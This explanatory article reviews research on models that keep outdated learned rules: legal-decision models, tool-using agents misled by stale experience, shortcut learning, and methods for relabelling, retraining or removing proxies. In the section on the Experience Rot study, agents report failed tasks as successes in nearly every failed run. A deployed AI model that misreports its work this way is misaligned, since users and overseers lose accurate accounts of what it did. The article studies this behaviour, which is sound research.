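Models trained on pre-war decisions lost between 11.2 and 27.2 points on decisions from the invasion period. Part of the general models' loss arose because the recent cases are harder, even for models trained on that period. Comparing models on the same recent cases gives a fairer estimate of 13.4 to 18.4 points for the loss due to old training data.

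This gap could reflect outdated rules or unfamiliar cases. Unfamiliar cases seem the more likely cause, because three of the four models trained on recent decisions did slightly better on pre-war cases than the models trained on those cases. If courts now decided many of the same facts differently, the models trained on recent decisions should have done worse.

Ovcharov's explanation is that new statutes mostly add to old ones without replacing them. If so, the older models lack the new rules, but the rules they learned are still valid for the cases they cover. But the general base model's score for dismissed claims fell most, by 21.8 points, and Ovcharov attributes this to new grounds for dismissal under martial law. The model may be applying an outdated rule when it predicts that courts will grant claims they now dismiss, though Ovcharov doesn't identify those cases. A direct test would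 use claims under provisions whose old and new versions lead to different outcomes.

The results of retraining in different orders also fit the additive explanation. When Ovcharov trained the two general models on the three periods in chronological order, they gained 16.5 and 19.0 points on the most recent cases and also improved on the oldest, by 6.2 and 1.8 points. Improving on both would be hard if the same facts often had opposite outcomes in the two periods, unless the text revealed the date. When trained in reverse order, the models lost 14.3 and 12.2 points on the most recent cases. Each result comes from only one or two training runs.

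The paper reports the models' scores on their own periods twice, and the two sets differ by up to 3.1 points without explanation. That discrepancy is too small to account for the main losses, but it is about as large as the gains on pre-war cases, so those gains are best read as showing no clear loss.

A much simpler model based on word counts scored 86.5, 83.7 and 69.3 on the three periods, far better than any of the neural models, but its scores also fell over time. Ovcharov suggests that it did well because it used the whole text, including phrases that state the outcome, while the neural models could read at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words). If such phrases matter, a change in how judges write could lower the scores even if the law stayed the same. Similarly, the models of the European Court would have lost a cue if the court had moved the word "represented" to another section.

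### Experience Rot

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model can pick up an outdated rule during a conversation, without any training. The paper studies agents that carry out requests by calling software tools. Unlike the bank's model, which has no way to learn about the factory, these agents could always find the tools' current documentation with one search.

The researchers built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, one calendar stores participants in a field called "attendees" and the other in "guests". Priority 1 is the highest in one task list, and priority 4 in the other. An agent first completed a task on one version, then received a similar task on either the same version (valid experience) or the other one (outdated experience). Other agents did only the final task. In the outdated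 condition, the old and new rules therefore conflict on every final task.

The changes were silent. If an agent used the old field, the calendar accepted the request, ignored the field and stored an event with no participants. Xu and colleagues ran 12,624 episodes with six models.

In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a value, such as 1 to 4 for priority, but not its meaning. Agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, those with valid experience in 100%, and those with outdated experience in 23%. Every agent with outdated experience used the old meaning on its first attempt, so the 23% are tasks in which the agent later corrected itself.

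These agents' errors were somewhat understandable, because they had learned what the numbers meant from the earlier request and the documentation didn't contradict it. But with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience still succeeded in only 26–49% of tasks, compared with 88–100% for agents without experience. Their success rate was 49% even when the tool definition they received listed the new field or values. One agent noticed that a field was missing from the definition and wrote, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

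Experience made the agents less likely to check the documentation. When the documentation was complete, agents without experience searched it in every run where it was the only source for the field names, and in 70% of runs where the meaning of a number had changed. Agents with experience searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether their experience was valid or outdated.

The agents also reported failures as successes, in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and 92% of those with incomplete documentation. Agents that read back the stored result usually recovered. With complete documentation, 94 of the 97 runs that used the old form and then read back the result succeeded, compared with one of the 184 that didn't. Qwen3.8-Flash, which always read back its results, succeeded in 93% of tasks with outdated experience and incomplete documentation, while MiniMax-M3, which almost never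 did, succeeded in 1%.

Outdated experience lowered success even when the earlier task was not in the same conversation. On tasks that depended on earlier information, an agent with outdated experience succeeded 47% of the time when it had the old conversation, 72% with a memory file it had written, 76% with notes retrieved from that file and 61% with a reusable script. With valid experience, it succeeded 91–100% of the time. Repetition lowered success further, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

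Xu and colleagues tried several remedies for agents with outdated experience:

| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Notice that the service has been updated | 50% | – |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | – |
| Same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% |
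| Service returns the stored record after each change | 79% | – |

The instruction in the system prompt backfired. Agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones, when the documentation had changed. The instruction worked almost perfectly when placed next to the request, but only if the documentation contained the answer. When the documentation was incomplete, only reading back the result helped much. Reading back more than doubled the number of model calls compared with valid experience, to 6.5 per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete.

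Earlier studies may have underestimated the problem because researchers often write an agent's history themselves. When Xu and colleagues wrote a history that included a check of the result, agents copied the check and succeeded in 88% of tasks. However, their services were small and changed only one detail at a time, and some real changes produce error messages. The 23% figure also comes from tests with incomplete documentation, which they did not preregister.

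### Habits in the context and habits in the weights

Xu and colleagues did not change any model's weights, and the same models succeeded without the earlier task and failed with it. The outdated rule was therefore in their context, the text a model receives before it answers. Deleting the old conversation or notes removes such a habit, but a habit in the weights carries over into every new conversation.

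The agents without experience had habits of the second kind, which clearing the context would not have changed. With incomplete documentation, they succeeded in every task when January was month 1, but in only 40% when it was month 0. They also succeeded in every task when the calendar measured events in minutes, but in 17% when it used seconds.

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how training strengthens habits in a model's weights. They fine-tuned seven models on recordings of agents at work, then replaced the task in a recording with one for which the recorded action was wrong. For example, if the agent had chosen a blue product, the new task might be to choose a red one on the same page. In most settings, the models repeated the old action more often as training continued. Only the task had changed, so unfamiliar surroundings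 can't explain this.

Training probably has this effect because a model can predict most recorded actions without using the task. If someone has just selected a colour and a size, the next step is usually to buy. A model that checks the product against the request and a model that follows the usual sequence would fit the recordings equally well, just as the officers' rule and the district rule both fit the bank's records. Making models restate the task did not solve the problem. One model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

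A developer can find where an outdated rule is stored by running the failed cases again in a new conversation, without old notes or examples. If the errors disappear, the rule was in the context. If they remain, it is probably in the weights. A bank's assistant could have the rule in both places if the bank fine-tuned it on old refusals and it also kept a note that applicants from Z are risky. Deleting the note would correct only some of its decisions, and the bank would have to change the weights to correct the rest.

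## Ways to replace an outdated learned rule

A developer can delete an outdated note from an agent's context or edit a written policy the model reads, but a rule in the weights stays until someone retrains the model or alters the weights directly. The simplest method is to retrain on the old and new cases together. This keeps part of the old rule, because the old cases still contain the correlation that no longer holds.

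### Retraining on old and new cases together

Suppose a proxy agreed with the correct decision in 95% of old cases but agrees in only 50% of new ones, which makes it useless for new cases. If old and new cases are pooled and 80% are old, the proxy agrees in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% of them. If grants and refusals are equally common and the proxy is equally reliable for both, a model that fits the pooled cases will treat the proxy as evidence with odds of 86 to 14, or about 6.1 to 1, although the odds should be even for new cases.

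Now take an applicant whose file otherwise favours a grant by 2 to 1, while the proxy points to refusal. If the two kinds of evidence are independent once the correct decision is known, their odds multiply:

| Old cases in the pool | Proxy agrees with the label | Odds the proxy contributes | Combined odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 19 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 for refusal |
| 80% | 86% | 6.1 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 for refusal |
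| 50% | 72.5% | 2.6 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 for refusal |
| 20% | 59% | 1.4 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 for a grant |
| 0% | 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 for a grant |

The model still rejects this applicant when half the records are new. The bank would have to cut the old cases to about 5% of the pool to bring the proxy's odds down to 1.1 to 1. The proxy would add nothing to a model that had learned the real criterion exactly, but many models learn it only roughly.

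Stale labels can keep a retrained model following the old rule. If the bank lowers its threshold from three times the instalment to twice, applicants with ratios between two and three are labelled "refused" in the old files and "granted" in the new ones. A model that gives the most common answer for such applicants will keep refusing all of them until the new files outnumber the old. Adding the date as a feature would help, since the pool covers both periods, but the model would then have to learn the new rule mainly from the new cases.

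### Discarding old cases

The bank could drop the old cases or count each one less. Giving each of 800 old cases one-sixteenth the weight of each of 200 new ones has the same effect on the proxy's odds as a pool with 20% old cases. But the model also loses whatever it had learned from the old cases that was still correct.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, measured this cost on Tencent's advertising platform. The platform had 32 established policies, and regulators' concerns led to five new ones, such as bans on tutoring ads that promise exam shortcuts and on ads that provoke anxiety about looks. Ads approved under the old policies might break the new ones, so some of the old "compliant" labels were stale. The researchers had about 168,000 examples of old violations but only 32,700 of new ones. Results for one model, in per cent (recall is the share of violations a model finds, and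 precision is the share of its accusations that are right):

| Training data | Recall, old policies | Recall, new policies | Precision, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old labels only | 85.8 | 44.3 | 37.4 |
| New-policy examples only | 43.2 | 74.8 | 77.4 |
| New examples and 40% of the old data | 78.5 | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| ARGUS, which relabels old cases | 84.1 | 83.6 | 79.5 |

Training on the new examples alone halved the model's recall on the old policies. Mixing in old data restored most of that recall but made the model slightly worse on the new policies. Discarding the old data is less risky if the new cases also cover everything the old rules covered, as they might for a bank that still receives every kind of application.

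### Relabelling old cases under the new policy

ARGUS keeps the old ads and corrects their labels. The model is first trained on the mixed data, then argues, as prosecutor, that an old ad breaks a new policy. A second model defends the ad, and a third, the umpire, looks up the relevant clauses and some expert-labelled examples before deciding. For example, one ad offered to teach six years of maths in 15 days. The defender called this a rhetorical device, but the umpire ruled that it exploited parents' anxiety. Training then rewards the first model for reaching the umpire's verdict by similar reasoning.

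A final stage uses a similar debate to recheck old ads that the model passes as compliant despite giving them a fairly high probability of breaking a new policy. Recall on the new policies rose from 73.3% after the initial round to 79.2% after relabelling and 83.6% after the final stage. Removing the defender from the debate lowered precision to 68.4%, and removing the prosecutor lowered recall to 69.5%.

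In a live test on a small share of Tencent's traffic, the proportion of violations missed fell from 1.42% to 0.92%, and false alarms fell slightly. The method did less well on a public set of Chinese memes. It found only 48.2% of the violations in the new category, though this was more than the 15.2% found by a model trained on old labels.

These results measure the final model, so they don't show how often the umpire's new labels were right. The umpire is a trained model too, so it could apply an outdated rule of its own to thousands of old cases. Ji and colleagues also tested only new policies that added prohibitions. An institution that relaxes a rule, as the bank does when it lowers its threshold, needs to relabel old refusals as approvals.

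### Using the text of the rule change

If a computer can run both the old rule and the new one, comparing them shows which labels could have changed. For example, if a bank lowers its ratio threshold from three to two, only applicants with ratios between two and three need new labels. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) extends this idea to rules with many conditions.

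Suppose the hospital-visit benefit raises its capital limit from £3,000 to £5,000. The decision can change only for claimants with capital between those amounts, and even among them, a claimant who is not married to the patient remains ineligible. Lamaakal proves the general version for rules built from "and", "or" and "not". A label cannot change if every path from the altered condition to the final answer passes through an "and" that an unaltered condition makes false or an "or" that an unaltered condition makes true.

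The system keeps the labels it can certify in this way and runs the new rule on the remaining cases. Where the rule depends on something a computer can't evaluate, such as good character, the system picks a few cases for people to label. It then updates the model on the changed cases and a sample of unchanged ones, so that the model doesn't forget the unchanged ones.

Lamaakal tested the method on payments, census records, network traffic and scientific papers, with invented rules and revisions:

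| Method | Accuracy | Old records re-examined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 82.7% | 0% | 0 s |
| Train on the most recent 20% | 88.5% | 20% | 389 s |
| Re-examine records at random | 88.8% | 14.7% | 210 s |
| Re-examine records the change could affect | 92.3% | 14.7% | 179 s |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 993 s |

Some of the paper's figures are hard to accept. It reports that the method found 94.6% of the records whose labels changed, but the proof implies that it should find all of them. It also reports that a random 14.7% of the records included 71.1% of the changed ones, when it should include only about 14.7% of them. The proof doesn't depend on these figures and is the better reason to take the method seriously.

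Relabelling everything took under 17 minutes on average, so the shortcut saves little time when the rule is quick to run. It saves much more when each label requires a search through several databases or an official's time. The bigger obstacle is that most policies are written in prose, which someone must first translate into executable conditions. Lamaakal argues that an institution that has done this may still need a trained model, because the full rule may be too slow to run on every request or may need information that isn't available when the decision is due.

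### Deciding when to refit

Retraining costs money, and a smaller correction is sometimes enough. Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, compare three choices: retain the model, recalibrate its output using a few new labels, or refit it. They score each choice by

−E(MSE) − (λ/2) × risk − (θ/2) × ambiguity

where MSE is the mean squared error of the quantity someone wants to estimate from the model's predictions. Risk is the variation in that error due to sampling, and ambiguity is the variation due to not knowing how far the model has decayed. The weights λ and θ express how much the user dislikes each. Refitting removes the ambiguity but uses up money that could have paid for more data.

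The main example is a data centre in New South Wales that forecasts its electricity costs. In 1997 the state's grid joined Victoria's, which changed the relationship between demand and price. The method did not use the date of the merger, but it selected recalibration before the merger and refitting afterwards. On a monthly bill of about $33.3 million, the errors totalled $1.26 million with the old model, $0.84 million with recalibration and $0.41 million with refitting.

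The researchers also applied their method retrospectively to Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches. Google updated the model only once, in 2009, and it later overestimated cases by a factor of two. Using only data from before those overestimates, the method favoured refitting by 2011 for almost any choice of λ and θ.

Hoffman and colleagues designed the method to estimate statistics, and two of its assumptions are doubtful for decision models. It assumes that fresh labels will be available at regular intervals, but a bank doesn't get labels from applicants it refuses. It also assumes that the refitted model will be as accurate as the old one once was, but a model refitted on pooled records may keep part of the old rule.

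In one credit-risk audit, refitting the models would probably have gained little. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on Lending Club loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3% between those years. The old models still ranked borrowers almost as well as models trained on 2016 loans. Their predicted risks were too low, but adding one constant to every borrower's log-odds corrected most of the error. This multiplies each borrower's odds of default by about 1.6, so a predicted risk of 10% becomes about 15%.

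Such a recalibration leaves the order of applicants unchanged, so it won't help people from Z if a model wrongly ranks them below equally solvent people from elsewhere. Shoeibi and colleagues also warn that when they planted changes, their tests detected only fairly large ones, so smaller changes may have gone unnoticed.

### Removing a known proxy

Relabelling can't remove a proxy when the old labels are still correct. After incomes in district Z recover, the officers' past refusals there are still correct for the people they refused, so a model trained on them can learn the district rule again. The developer has to break the link between district and decision in the training data, or reduce how much the model relies on that link.

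Most methods divide the cases into groups by label and proxy. The bank's 1,000 applications contain 190 refusals and 10 grants in Z, and 20 refusals and 780 grants elsewhere. Balancing makes the four groups the same size. The district then matches the decision in half the cases and contributes even odds, as in the last row of the table of pooled data. But if the bank cuts every group to ten, it uses only 40 of its 1,000 files. If it instead repeats cases until every group matches the largest, each successful applicant from Z appears 78 times, and a flexible model may memorise those ten people. Balancing also raises the share of refusals from 21% to 50%, so the bank would have to recalibrate the scores.

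In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) combined balancing with a second technique. They split a network's internal encoding of an image into one part for the diagnosis and another for the confounder, such as the patient's sex, and penalised any statistical dependence between the two. The combination worked better than balancing alone and took about as much computation.

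Group-robust training keeps all the cases but gives more weight to the groups on which the model currently performs worst. A large network also needs a strong penalty on large parameter values to keep it from memorising the small groups.

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes much less compute than retraining the whole network. It assumes that the network has learned the real criterion as well as the proxy, but the final layer gives the proxy too much weight. The developer freezes the earlier layers and refits the final one on a small, balanced set of cases, preferably ones the network hasn't seen.

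Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods on image data. In most of their datasets the proxy was extremely reliable in at least one class, and each group of exceptions had only eight training images. The tasks included recognising smiles in photographs with a misleading watermark and detecting cancer in tissue samples whose colour depended on the hospital. The averages over all nine datasets, in per cent, are:

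| Method | Mean accuracy across groups | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group-robust training | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| Remove the proxy's direction from the activations | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| Penalise sensitivity to that direction | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| Add expert-checked altered images | 84.1 | 63.4 |

The most successful method alters each training image until the model changes its answer, then shows the result to an expert. If the expert says the true answer hasn't changed, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. These images supply exceptions to the learned rule that the original data lacked. A bank could similarly change an applicant's district from Z to another on paper and ask an officer whether the decision should change. The comparison with other methods somewhat favours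 this one, because its "expert" was a second model trained on balanced data, which provided knowledge the others lacked.

The test also put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. The researchers reused training images for the balanced set so that every method had the same data. The networks had already memorised most of these images, so there was almost no error left to correct. On the ovarian follicle dataset, the only one with 93 images per group, last-layer retraining raised mean accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, the second-best result.

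Four of the five methods require knowing which cases contain the proxy. A bank that suspects the district is a proxy already has this information, because every application lists the district. Delzer and Bender tried to identify the cases automatically by clustering maps of the image regions each decision relied on, but got no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. For unrecorded proxies, *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches the model's internal encoding for likely shortcuts and retrains the model to ignore them, without needing group labels.

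### Whether retraining deletes a proxy

A model whose decisions no longer depend on a proxy may still give it some weight. In the example with one true feature and one larger proxy, 100,000 training steps produced a weight of 6.1 on the true feature and 0.49 on the proxy. If training continues on new data in which the proxy is right half the time, halving the proxy's weight takes about 3,000 steps, because the model already gets every case right by a wide margin and each step is therefore tiny. A model trained from scratch on the new data would never give the proxy any weight.

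Experiments on real networks also find that some reliance on the proxy remains after retraining. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), a network had learned to use an irrelevant marker in photographs. Adding the marker changed 33.5% of its predictions, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Further training on relevant counterexamples reduced this to about 10.1%, removing roughly 72% of the excess over the clean network.

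Fine-tuning can leave a proxy in place if the new data still link it to the outcome. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a chest X-ray model with a component that responded to text in the corner of the image. After the whole model was fine-tuned, the component still responded to the text in 121 of the 123 images where it had done so before. This is weak evidence about retraining in general, because the text still correlated with the diagnosis in the new data, so nothing in training discouraged the model from using it. But when a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own records, those records may well contain the same kind of correlation.

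Where the network encodes the proxy also matters. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that earlier layers mostly encode the spurious feature, while later layers lose the real one. If so, refitting only the last layer would reduce the proxy's effect on the answer but leave its encoding in place.

Some researchers edit the weights directly. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, subtract a language model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones, break the difference into components and keep only the leading ones. On a dataset of online comments, this cut the accuracy gap due to the proxy by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. They call the evidence preliminary, and the method can only remove what fine-tuning added. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025)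 describes a method that changes only one weight to stop a model from relying on a chosen feature.

For the applicant, suppressing the rule works as well as deleting it, as long as the suppression lasts. But later training on data with the old link could strengthen the proxy again, so a bank that has suppressed the district rule should rerun its dedicated test set after every update. Training from scratch is safer if the bank has enough clean data.

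### Approving some cases the model would refuse

All these methods need correct labels for the cases the old rule gets wrong. A bank that trains on repayment but refuses everyone from Z gets no labels from Z. Lenders sometimes use reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved, but the estimates are based on loans the bank did make and may miss a change in Z entirely. Exploration means deliberately approving some applicants the model would refuse, as in the trial of 100 loans in Z.

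Suppose the bank earns 300 on a repaid loan and loses 2,700 on a default, so it breaks even at a risk of 10%. The trial would lose about 60,000 if the risk in Z is still 30%, and earn about 15,000 if it has fallen to 5%. If it has fallen, the bank could then make 500 loans a year in Z and earn 75,000 from them annually. The trial is worthwhile if the chance that the risk has fallen is above 40% when the bank counts one year of those profits, or above 20% when it counts three. News of the new employer might be enough to justify the trial.

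The bank can spread the cost by approving each applicant it would otherwise refuse with a small, known probability, such as 5%. When it retrains the model, it counts each of these loans 20 times to represent the applicants it turned away. Lending only to the best-paid applicants from Z would be cheaper, but the bank would learn little about the others.

The ethical objection is that borrowers who default may end up with debts and damaged credit records so that the bank can improve its model. A lottery also treats applicants in the same position differently. But if the risk has fallen to 5%, refusing everyone denies loans to the 95 in every 100 applicants who would have repaid. For small loans, the trial seems defensible if the bank tells applicants about it, caps the amounts and absorbs the losses from defaults. The objection is much stronger when a mistake could kill a patient, or when releasing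 a defendant puts other people at risk.

This kind of exploration is unnecessary when the correct label is a decision rather than an outcome. A benefits office can have an official who knows the current rule review a random sample of the model's refusals, without having to pay anyone who doesn't qualify. In Tencent's system, human reviewers similarly label a sample of ads, and those labels go back into training. Such a check can correct mistaken refusals only if the sample includes cases the model rejected.
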